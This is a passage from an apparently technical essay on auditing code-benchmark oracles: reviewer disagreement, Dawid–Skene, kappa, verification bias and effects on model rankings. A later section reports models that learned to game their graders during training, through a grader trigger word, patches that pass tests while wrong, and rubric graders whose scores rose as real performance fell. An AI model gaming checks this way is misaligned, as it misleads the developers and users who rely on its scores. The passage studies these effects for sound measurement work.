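Single reviews have a total error of 2.8 points throughout. Pairs do worse than that once the chance in the first column exceeds about 71%. That could easily happen when both reviewers helped write the tasks and compare each program with the same reference solution, as CONCUR's reviewers did.

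Two reviewers are less likely to miss the same faults if they have different backgrounds or use different methods. One could work through a checklist while the other writes inputs intended to make the program fail. This won't help with faults that neither reviewer knows enough to recognize.

Known-answer controls are another way to use the second half of the budget. If t is 70%, an auditor could have one reviewer read each of 200 programs from the sample and 30 controls known to be wrong, then use the share of controls caught to correct the estimate. By the variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen correction, the total error is about 2.5 points, the same as for independent pairs. This design requires the planted faults to be about as hard to find as the real ones, but it avoids the assumption that two reviewers miss different faults.

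## How should disagreements between reviewers be settled?

Two reviewers working separately will sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same program, but the precision estimate needs one label per program. Even experts disagree often. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers, three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

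### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reviewer misreads where a loop stops | Point to the line and correct the label |
| Missing evidence | One reviewer ran the program with many threads, and the other only read it | Share or collect the evidence, then judge again |
| An unclear task | The task doesn't say whether the output must be in order | Make one ruling for the task, or leave the program unresolved |
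| A different standard | One reviewer fails a program for poor style | Clarify the written standard and recheck every program it affects |

Every reviewer can miss the same slip. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) reports a boundary error (500 versus 501) that the human reviewers did not flag and a language model later found.

Missing evidence can look like a difference of opinion. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two people labelled 32 recordings of AI agents repairing software with a visual interface. Many of their disagreements were over whether to label a step "not observed" or "unknown". More debate won't settle such disagreements if the recording doesn't show what the agent did.

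Similar conflicts can need different remedies. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, had 57 questions out of 1,500 on which two stages of labelling conflicted. A senior researcher checked whether each question was faulty or merely fitted more than one category. The team removed 21 of the questions and kept the other 36 with a flag.

A ruling on an unclear task or standard should also apply to programs the reviewers agreed on, because both reviewers may have passed a program by reading the task in the same lenient way.

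### Five ways to reach a final label

Discussion is the quickest way to correct slips and share evidence. A reviewer who has found an input that breaks the program can show it to the other. CONCUR's reviewers talked first and took only the disagreements they couldn't resolve to a third author. The main weakness of discussion is that the more senior or stubborn reviewer may win without being right. Auditors can reduce this risk by letting reviewers change a label only for a stated reason about the program.

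A third reviewer faces no pressure to compromise and reads only the disputed programs. But one person then decides every hard case, and nobody rechecks the programs the first two agreed on. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, addressed the second problem by having senior reviewers recheck a random 5% of examples each week.

The third reviewer also needs the option to reject both labels. In *Peerify* (2026), two language models labelled claims from peer reviews, and a person settled their disagreements without knowing which model had given which label. In about one dispute in ten, neither label was right. For a program, the extra option would be "the task doesn't settle this".

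Majority vote requires three people to read every program, but it prevents a single careless reviewer from deciding the result. For *CheckerBench* (2026), three people labelled 600 items to test an AI judge. They disagreed on 57, and majority vote settled all of them. Ties can still occur if reviewers may abstain, as happened with two of the 24 findings in *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment*.

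A more serious problem is that two reviewers who miss a fault can outvote the one who found it. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of wrong programs, a majority vote of three catches 78% of them, but at least one reviewer finds the fault in 97%.

The fourth procedure counts any objection as failure. This makes sense when every objection comes with a failing input, since one such input proves the program wrong. When reviewers can object without one, their wrongful rejections add up. If each reviewer rejects 2% of correct programs, three reviewers will together reject about 6%.

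In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule using programs instead of human reviewers. They ran AI-written test inputs on several accepted solutions to each contest problem, and rejected an input if any solution failed to finish or gave a different answer. Human reviewers later examined a sample of the rejected inputs and jointly judged an estimated 3.60% of them valid.

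### The Dawid–Skene model

The fifth procedure estimates how often each reviewer makes mistakes and weights their verdicts accordingly. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable.

In a program audit, the unknowns are the precision θ and, for each reviewer j, the chance sⱼ of confirming a correct program and the chance tⱼ of catching a wrong one.

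1. Give each program a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of reviewers who confirmed it.
2. Estimate θ as the average of these probabilities. Estimate each sⱼ and tⱼ from the reviewer's verdicts, counting a program with a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a correct program and 0.2 of a wrong one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate each program's probability of being correct:

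P(correct | verdicts) = θG / (θG + (1 − θ)B)

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

G is the probability of the observed verdicts if the program is correct. It is the product of one factor per reviewer, which is sⱼ if reviewer j confirmed and 1 − sⱼ if reviewer j rejected. B is the probability of the same verdicts if the program is wrong, and its factors are 1 − tⱼ for a confirmation and tⱼ for a rejection.

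Dawid–Skene is most useful when reviewers make one kind of error more often than the other, as people reviewing programs usually do. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three labels per item. When annotators' error rates depended on the true class, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

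Two reviewers aren't enough to estimate the model's five unknowns, because their verdicts on a set of programs give four counts, only three of which are free to vary once the total is fixed. Three reviewers give seven free counts, and the model then has seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three reviewers are enough if their verdicts carry some information and their errors are independent given the true label.

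The assumption that reviewers err independently is the method's main weakness. If all three reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the model treats their agreement as evidence that the programs are correct. With only three reviewers, the model can usually fit the counts exactly, which leaves no spare data to test the assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how difficult each item is.

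The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that, on safety ratings of AI conversations, the model treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. It would likewise treat a reviewer as incompetent for reading a vague task differently from the others.

### One sample and five estimates

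Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 100 accepted programs and disagree on 10. A third reviewer, C, also reads all 100 without seeing their verdicts.

| Verdicts of A and B | Programs | Of these, C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both confirm | 84 | 1 |
| Only A rejects | 7 | 3 |
| Only B rejects | 3 | 1 |
| Both reject | 6 | 4 |

Suppose also that A and B would call 7 of the 10 disputed programs correct after discussion, and that a separate arbiter who read their reasons would call 5 correct. The counts and these two outcomes are invented, and the other results follow from the counts.

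| Procedure | Estimated precision |
|---|---|
| Discussion between A and B | 91% |
| Arbiter | 89% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 90% |
| Any objection from A or B counts as failure | 84% |
| Dawid–Skene with A, B and C | 87% |

The estimates differ by up to seven points, although they all use the same original verdicts from A and B. Readers of an audit report that gives only the final percentage can't tell how disagreements were settled.

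Dawid–Skene gives a lower figure than majority vote because it allows for faults that only one reviewer caught, or none. It estimates that reviewer A catches 80% of wrong programs and confirms 97.0% of correct ones. The corresponding rates are 57% and 98.2% for B, and 67% and 99.7% for C.

Take the program that A and B confirmed and C rejected. The two products in the formula are

θG = 0.870 × 0.970 × 0.982 × 0.0031 = 0.0026

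(1 − θ)B = 0.130 × 0.20 × 0.43 × 0.67 = 0.0074

so the program has a 74% chance of being wrong, despite the two votes in its favour. C's objection outweighs them because C hardly ever rejects a correct program. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a similar example, in which two of three annotators choose a category that has only an 11% chance of being right.

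With 100 programs, however, these rates depend on a few verdicts. If C had rejected one more of the six programs that A and B both rejected, the majority estimate would still be 90%, but the Dawid–Skene estimate would rise to 88.7%. For an audit of this size, the model is better used to check a simpler procedure than to produce the main result.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A and B agree on 90% of the programs. But both confirm most programs, so they would often agree even if each one's rejections fell on programs at random. Cohen's kappa compares their observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

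κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative. A confirms 87 programs and B confirms 91, so chance agreement is

Pₑ = 0.87 × 0.91 + 0.13 × 0.09 = 0.803

and kappa is (0.90 − 0.803)/(1 − 0.803) = 0.49.

Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words like "moderate" or "substantial". In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted and recommends reporting a confidence interval.

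Auditors have to calculate agreement from the first labels, before any discussion or arbitration. Once reviewers A and B have settled all their disputes, they agree on 100% of the programs and kappa is 1, however often they disagreed at first. *CheckerBench* calculated agreement from its 1,800 original labels for this reason, and *CUA-SWE* also reports agreement before adjudication.

High agreement, whether measured by kappa or any other statistic, doesn't show that the labels are right. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Known-answer controls can reveal such shared mistakes.

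### Why kappa can be zero when almost all labels match

In the *KernelAudit* study of GPU programs, two reviewers judged whether each of 120 sampled programs had an honestly measured running time. Li and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the programs, but that kappa was −0.006.

The published figures fit the following counts. One reviewer called 119 programs honest and the other called 117 honest. They gave their few remaining labels to different programs and used different labels for them, such as "dishonest" and "unknown". Observed agreement is then 116/120, or 96.67%, and chance agreement is

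119/120 × 117/120 = 96.69%

Kappa is negative because the observed agreement is just below the level expected by chance. When nearly all labels are the same, chance agreement is already close to 100%, so a few disagreements can bring the observed agreement down to that level or below it.

A single program can therefore change kappa a great deal. On another 330 programs, the same question produced 99.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.497. These figures fit both reviewers calling one program dishonest and each flagging one more that the other did not. Without the program they both flagged, kappa would have been close to zero again.

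Kappa is zero if one reviewer confirms every program, whatever the other does. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, found this on some subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. The zero is partly justified, because such a reviewer provides no evidence about which items are wrong. But it can mislead readers into thinking that the two reviewers seldom agreed.

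High agreement is more likely to give a high kappa when both labels are common. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators check 200 attempts by AI agents that a benchmark had accepted. An AI judge had labelled half of these attempts as genuine successes and half as lucky. The annotators agreed on 97.5%, close to the *KernelAudit* figure, but kappa was higher, at 0.95.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative with a different formula for chance agreement. With two labels, it uses

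Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of programs that the reviewers confirm. For A and B, π is 0.89, so Pₑ is 0.196 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.196)/(1 − 0.196) = 0.88. With the counts suggested above for *KernelAudit*, the version for three labels gives about 0.97.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that other statisticians object that AC1 isn't a corrected version of kappa, because it rests on a different model of chance.

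If two reviewers in a precision audit each reject 5% of programs at random, they will agree on 90.5% of programs on average. Their kappa will be about 0 but their AC1 will be about 0.90, so a high AC1 doesn't show that reviewers find the same faults.

The safest course is to print the four counts for A and B (84, 7, 3 and 6) beside any coefficient. Readers can then see that A and B made 22 rejections in total, 12 of them on programs they both rejected. They therefore agreed on 55% of rejections, compared with 94% of confirmations. This matters because an audit needs its reviewers to be reliable on rejections.

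### Three audits with many disagreements

The *KernelAudit* reviewers disagreed on at least one question for 29 of the 120 sampled programs, and a third person settled every dispute. Across these and the other 330 programs, the third person made 119 rulings on 102 programs and wrote down a reason for each of the 102. Of these rulings, 49 adopted the first reviewer's label and 70 the second's.

The published agreement rates imply that 86 of the 119 rulings were about whether a program had handed its main work to a library without declaring it. Another 27 were about whether its output was correct, and 6 were about the timing. So many disputes over one question suggest that the reviewers needed a clearer rule on what counts as a declaration. An arbiter's choice between two readings of a rule doesn't show which one the benchmark's designers intended.

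Li and colleagues' intervals don't allow for the chance that another arbiter would have ruled differently.

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) involved a harder task. AI judges compared class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a system and how they relate, with written descriptions of the same systems. The judges reported 428 problems. Two annotators with modelling expertise labelled each problem valid, invalid or uncertain, and initially agreed on only 65% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that allows for missing labels, was 0.32.

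A third annotator then decided all the disputed and uncertain cases. The first two had disagreed on about 150 of the 428 labels. In the final labels, 63.7% of the problems reported by the best model counted as valid, compared with 35.5% and 31.6% for the other two models. The four-point gap between the two weaker models could easily have come from the third annotator's decisions, but the best model's lead is harder to explain that way.

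Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication produces usable labels but does not remove the ambiguity of the task. Different diagrams can be reasonable readings of the same description, so some disputes may have no right answer.

Liang and colleagues did not resolve the disagreements between their reviewers. They sampled 300 of the test inputs that their panel of programs had rejected. Two doctoral students in software engineering independently labelled each input as valid, outside the permitted range, malformed, ambiguous or impossible to judge from the information given. The students did not know how the programs had behaved.

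The reviewers gave the same label to 275 of 300 inputs, for a kappa of 0.823. Of the 25 disagreements, 18 were only about why an input was invalid, so they didn't affect the main result. The other seven were about whether the input was valid. Auditors should separate disputes over the verdict from disputes over the type of fault, because only the first kind changes the precision.

The form offered two labels for unclear cases, but neither student used them. This could mean that contest problems are unusually precise, or that people prefer a definite answer even when they have doubts.

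Liang and colleagues set aside 67 inputs for later discussion or a third reviewer. These were the 25 disagreements, the 18 inputs that both students had called valid, and 24 others on which they agreed. Including agreed cases is more useful than setting aside only the disagreements, because a third reviewer could also find errors that both students made.

### Counting unresolved programs both ways

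Some programs should stay unresolved because the task doesn't say enough. If reviewers finally agree that c programs out of n are correct and leave u unresolved, the auditor can count the unresolved ones first as all wrong and then as all correct. The share of correct programs in the sample then lies between

c/n and (c + u)/n

In the invented sample, suppose evidence settles seven of the ten disputes, four as correct and three as wrong, and the other three remain unresolved because the task is unclear. Counting those three as wrong gives a lower bound of 88%, and counting them as correct gives an upper bound of 91%. In a weighted sample, each unresolved program has to keep its weight in both calculations.

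Dropping unresolved cases is simpler but can bias the result. Song and colleagues excluded five disagreements and one inconclusive case. They reported that people confirmed 86 of the remaining 94 attempts that the AI judge had flagged as lucky, or 91.5%. Their counts show that the judge had also flagged all six excluded cases. Including them would put the confirmed share between 86% and 92%, depending on how they are resolved, so the published figure is close to the upper bound.

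These bounds cover every way the unresolved programs could turn out but ignore sampling error, so they are not a confidence interval, which covers only sampling error. *KernelAudit* makes this distinction for a set of 62 selected programs. Reviewers had labelled 60 clean and one defective, and had not seen the remaining one. The defective share of the set is therefore between 1/62 (1.6%) and 2/62 (3.2%), and these limits involve no sampling.

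An auditor can allow for both problems by calculating an interval for each bound and reporting the range from the lowest end to the highest. For the invented sample, the Wilson interval for 88 correct programs starts at 80.2% and the one for 91 ends at 95.2%. If the sample were 100 times as large, with the same shares, the combined range would shrink to between 87.3% and 91.5%. Beyond that, only a clearer task or standard could narrow the range much, because 3% of the programs would still be unresolved however many were audited.

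The same method works for the test inputs. The students jointly judged 3.60% of the rejected inputs valid and 94.41% invalid, after weighting. If all the disputed inputs were valid, the valid share would be 5.59%. With Liang and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two figures, the valid share ranges from 2.2% to 8.2%. The main conclusion, that most of the rejected inputs were invalid, doesn't depend on how the seven disputes are settled.

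### What a disagreement log should record

A log should preserve the first labels and show how each dispute ended. An entry could look like this (the case is invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | No. 47, task 12 |
| First labels | A: wrong; B: correct |
| Reasons given before discussion | A: items come out in the wrong order. B: every item arrives |
| Evidence | Saved output from A's run with two threads |
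| Cause | The task doesn't say whether order matters |
| Decision | By an arbiter who saw both reasons but not the reviewers' names |
| Final label | Unresolved |
| Follow-up | Checked the nine other programs for task 12 for the same issue |

Auditors should write down each reviewer's reasons before the reviewers discuss a disagreement, since people may later remember only the argument that won. Auditors should also record and date any changes to the standard, so that readers can tell which version the reviewers used to judge each program.

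*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI judges, fixed its adjudication rules before anyone labelled an item. It released the rules with a log of amendments, the packet the annotators received and the sheets they returned.

Totals are useful too. *CUA-SWE* reports that adjudication covered 110 fields on which the reviewers disagreed and changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels. Readers who also have the individual entries can apply a different procedure to the same initial labels and see how much the estimated precision changes.

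## What does the estimate say about benchmark scores and rankings?

Huang and colleagues infer from a precision of 92% that CONCUR is a reliable benchmark. But people use a benchmark to learn what share of tasks a model can solve and which model is better. For both purposes, they also need to know about the programs the oracle rejected.

### From precision to the true pass rate

Let a be the share of programs that the oracle accepts, θ its precision, and r the share of rejected programs that are in fact correct. The true pass rate is

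T = aθ + (1 − a)r

CONCUR's oracle accepted 829 of 2,645 programs, so a is 31.3% and the first term is 31.3% × 92.2% = 28.9%. The true pass rate would be 28.9% if every rejected program were wrong. Each percentage point of r adds 0.69 points, because the oracle rejected 68.7% of the programs.

| Rejected programs that are correct (r) | True pass rate | Reported score of 31.3% is | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
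| 0% | 28.9% | 2.5 points too high | 100% |
| 3.6% | 31.3% | right | 92.2% |
| 5% | 32.3% | 1.0 point too low | 89.4% |
| 10% | 35.8% | 4.4 points too low | 80.8% |
| 20% | 42.6% | 11.3 points too low | 67.8% |

An audit of accepted programs can't show whether the score is too high or too low, because it doesn't count the correct programs that the oracle rejected. If 3.6% of the 1,816 rejected programs were correct, those roughly 65 programs would offset the estimated 65 wrong programs among the accepted ones. The oracle's recall would equal its precision only in that case.

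Nobody has measured r for CONCUR. Some rejections came from crashes that Huang and colleagues trace to the Java version and the test environment, and those programs may be correct. Many other rejected programs didn't compile, which makes them wrong if the standard requires a program that runs. The choice of standard affects r as well as precision. Huang and colleagues inspected 23 programs that the oracle had rejected for using a single thread, and 19 of them contained code designed for several threads but never started those threads. The task asked for a multithreaded program, so these rejections were right, but a reviewer who looked only at the design might disagree.

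Raising an oracle's precision can make the score less accurate. Suppose r is 5%, and new checks reject 50 of the wrong programs that CONCUR accepted, without rejecting any correct ones. Precision rises from 92% to 98%, but the score falls to 29.5%, further below the true 32.3%. The old score was closer because the wrongly accepted programs partly offset the wrongly rejected ones. In their review of patch correctness, Wu and colleagues recommend judging a strengthened oracle by both the invalid patches it catches and the valid alternatives it still accepts.

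### Verification bias

Verification bias is the medical term for the problem of checking mainly the positive results. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) defines it as the bias that occurs when a patient's test result affects whether doctors perform the definitive examination.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

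| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives 67 of 117 cancers detected, a sensitivity of 57%. The scan's precision, 50/75, doesn't need this correction if the people biopsied after an abnormal scan are typical of everyone who had one.

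CONCUR's audit is the extreme case because it included no negatives. Recall calculated from its sample alone would be 106 out of 106, and any other oracle audited this way would also have a recall of 100%.

The remedy is to sample both groups. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, apply it to software that searches patient records for a disease. Doctors read the record of every patient the software flags, plus a random sample of the rest, which the researchers weight by its chance of selection. For a benchmark with too many accepted programs to read, the auditor can sample those as well. With n₁ accepted and n₀ rejected programs reviewed, the variance of the estimated pass rate is about

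a²θ(1 − θ)/n₁ + (1 − a)²r(1 − r)/n₀

If r is near 5%, the best way to divide 230 reviews in CONCUR is to read about 83 accepted and 147 rejected programs. The 95% margin is then about 3 points, so the audit could detect a badly wrong score but couldn't distinguish 31.3% from 32.3%. The auditor can do better by setting aside programs that don't compile, which need no review if the standard rules them out.

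When reviewers find few correct programs among the rejects, finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate of recall substantially. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of 435 women that reported 100% sensitivity for a cervical cancer test. They calculate that one missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

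METR separately checked 31 patches that the SWE-bench Verified grader had rejected and found a valid one for 1 of 27 issues. This is small-scale evidence about wrongly rejected patches, which an audit of accepted patches can't provide. If the issues were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of issues with a valid rejected patch would run from 0.1% to 19%. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so the true uncertainty is greater.

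Even so, on SWE-bench Verified, wrongly rejected patches can explain only part of the raw 35-point gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions. The models failed the tests on about 42% of their attempts, so wrongly rejected patches would add about 1.6 points to the share of mergeable work at the observed rate and 8 points at the upper limit, leaving a gap of at least 27 points. The same result for CONCUR would put the true pass rate anywhere from 29.0% to 41.9%, a range that includes the reported score. The direction of the error is clearer for SWE-bench Verified because the maintainers refused so many of the patches that passed the tests.

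*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) asks models to repair software for a mobile robot, and its oracle runs each repaired robot in a simulator. Tuzikov audited the oracle for both false accepts and false rejects from the start. On cases labelled independently of the oracle, the audit found one false reject in 6 and two false accepts in 8. Tuzikov gives fractions because percentages would suggest more accuracy than such small samples allow. An earlier round had found a false-reject rate of 43.8%, which turned out to be caused by a defect in the grader. An audit of accepted repairs alone would have missed this defect.

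Tuzikov wrote 11 counterfeit patches that hide a failure without repairing it, and 5 correct patches that differ from the reference. The oracle accepted all 16. Testing it on only the 5 correct patches would have given it a perfect score, but so would any oracle that accepts everything. Errors push the benchmark's repair rates both up and down, so they are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true rates, although Tuzikov describes them as bounds.

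### Precision depends on the programs being graded

Precision, as noted earlier, depends on the mix of programs as well as on the oracle. Let c be the share of all programs that are correct, g the share of correct programs that the oracle accepts, and h the share of wrong ones it accepts. Then

θ = cg / (cg + (1 − c)h)

The table uses an oracle that accepts 98% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones.

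| Programs that are correct | Programs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.3% | 42% |
| 30% | 39.9% | 74% |
| 50% | 56.5% | 87% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 96% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 99% |

The oracle is the same in every row. A team that audits it on a strong model's programs may report 96% precision, but if another team relies on that figure for a weak model, a quarter of the accepted programs may be incorrect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, gives a similar warning about thyroid lumps. Surgeons remove only a selected group, so a test's precision on those lumps doesn't apply to patients who come for a first assessment.

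CONCUR's 92.2% precision is an average over models that had very different numbers of programs accepted. If its oracle rejected no correct programs and accepted the same share of every model's wrong ones, the estimated 65 false accepts would be 3.4% of all wrong programs. At that rate, precision would be about 99% for GPT-5 (89 programs accepted), 87% for CodeQwen (25 accepted) and 69% for Magicoder (12 accepted). The real differences may be smaller, because weak models' wrong programs often fail to compile and the oracle never accepts those.

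Unequal precision doesn't by itself spoil a ranking. The share of programs the oracle accepts is

a = h + (g − h)c

If g and h are the same for every model and g is greater than h, a better model gets a higher expected score. In the table, the true gap of 50 points between the 30% and 80% rows shrinks to 41.5 points, but the order stays the same. Rankings can be wrong when g or h differs between models.

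Such differences can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders used in training. In one of them, a grader that worked without a reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If the same happens with programs, the oracle will exaggerate the strong model's lead.

### Models trained against the oracle

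Developers also use oracles to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, and training makes it more likely to write programs like the ones the oracle accepts. This reinforces false accepts along with correct programs.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, because a model can't learn to exploit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

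A model can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error. Another study trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a grader altered to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

A model trained against CONCUR's oracle could learn to write programs whose threads don't interact, since that avoids races and deadlocks. That fault appeared in under 2% of the audit sample but might then become common, and the 92% precision estimate would no longer apply.

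Tests in other benchmarks can be exploited too. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified that found, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. An audit of ordinary patches doesn't measure this risk, because those patches don't come from a search for wrong patches that pass.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracks a grader's errors during training. The model being trained answered medical and science questions, and a language model graded its answers against written criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

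| Grader | Subject | New credits that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved on a separate medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the grader's scores kept rising. An audit before training would have given little warning of this, because GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the checkers on 82.9% of the medical criteria.

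These criteria concern written answers, and the effect can be smaller for programs. Zhang's study of MBPP, which Gupta and Joshi include, found that weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has directly measured how much audits of fixed outputs understate the errors that training exploits. The safe course is to draw a fresh audit sample from any model trained on the oracle's verdicts.

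### Why a pooled figure can't protect a ranking

Suppose an oracle accepts programs from each of two models on 60% of tasks, with a precision of 95% for the first model and 85% for the second. If all the rejected programs are wrong, the models' true pass rates are 57% and 51%. The leaderboard would still show a tie, and an audit that pooled equal numbers of accepted programs from both models would estimate precision at 90% without showing the difference between them.

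CONCUR's audit averaged five reviews per model. With five reviews of each model here, the second model would show more errors than the first only 46% of the time. They would tie 43% of the time, and the better model would look worse 11% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would show a significant difference only if the result were at least as lopsided as four errors to none, which would happen about 0.2% of the time.

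Detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 140 reviews per model. A model that passes 60% of CONCUR's 115 tasks has only 69 accepted programs, so the auditors would have to read all of them.

The effect of false accepts on the ranking depends on the gap between the models' scores. GPT-5 leads CONCUR with 89 accepted programs, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 78 and Gemini 3 Pro with 76. At the average error rate, Claude and Gemini would each have about six false accepts. If Claude had three more than Gemini, their true order would be reversed, though a two-program lead would be too small to rank them reliably even with a perfect oracle. Ignoring any errors among the rejected programs, GPT-5 would fall behind Claude only if it had at least 12 more false accepts. Mistral 7B, with three accepted programs, would not be near the top at any plausible error rate.

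The audit also covered only scores based on one attempt per task. Huang and colleagues publish a second set of scores, for which a model gets three attempts per task and the oracle needs to accept only one. In that set, GPT-4o is credited with 95 tasks instead of 69 and moves from fourth place to second. Extra attempts give the oracle more chances to accept a wrong program. If a model can't solve a task and the oracle accepts 5% of its wrong programs, the model gets credit 5% of the time with one attempt and 14% of the time with three independent attempts.

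Stricter checking can reorder models. The added tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all 30 agents on its leaderboard. Fiedler compares two models on the biology questions mentioned earlier, for which the ground truth is available. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two language-model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model got the order right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

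### Validating the comparison

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, October 2026) argues that researchers should audit the exact difference they plan to report. Crayton used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about 180 nonexistent cities, films and scientists. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them.

On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F₁ score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts didn't rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

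Crayton's formula for the damage applies equally to two models. For each one, calculate the bias in its score:

b = h(1 − c) − (1 − g)c

The first term is the share of all programs that are falsely accepted, and the second is the share that are falsely rejected. The reported gap between models A and B differs from the true gap by b_A − b_B, so the errors cancel if the two biases are equal, even if both are large. In the 60% example, the biases are 3 and 9 points, so the models' reported scores are tied but their true scores differ by 6 points.

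To measure this directly, Crayton had two other language models rate the answers to four prompts for each of 300 model-question pairs. The table compares the scorer with the main rater.

| Comparison of prompts | Difference by the scorer | Difference by the main rater (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, or neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points (−3.2 to 7.8) |
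| Insisting that the thing exists and asking for a plain answer, or neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points (2.1 to 11.8) |
| The same insistent prompt, or an instruction to assume existence | −16.3 points | −16.7 points (−22.3 to −11.1) |

The first difference largely disappeared, and the other two kept their direction. The researcher couldn't have used a good overall F₁ score to predict which results would hold up. Crayton also used error rates from the smaller audit to correct the second difference, but the resulting interval, −14.6 to 19.7 points, was too wide to be useful.

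The study compared prompts, not models, and its reference labels came from language models instead of people. It is therefore better evidence for the method than for any particular error rate.

An auditor of a code benchmark could apply the method by drawing tasks at random and having reviewers read both models' programs for each, whether or not the oracle accepted them. Each oracle verdict scores +1 for a false accept, −1 for a false reject and 0 if it is right. The average difference between the models' scores estimates b_A − b_B, which the auditor subtracts from the gap on the leaderboard. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference in the example, the auditor would need about 120 to 250 tasks. The lower number applies if the oracle errs on the better model's programs only on tasks where it also errs on the other model's, because those errors cancel task by task.

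Reviewing every pair of 23 models this way would be far too much work. Benchmark authors could review only the few close comparisons they want to emphasise and report the other close models as tied.

### Flawed tasks, leaked answers and real work

Even perfect precision wouldn't make a score meaningful if the tasks were bad. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified tests demand unstated details. This problem mainly affects rejected programs, so an audit of accepted ones would reveal little of it.

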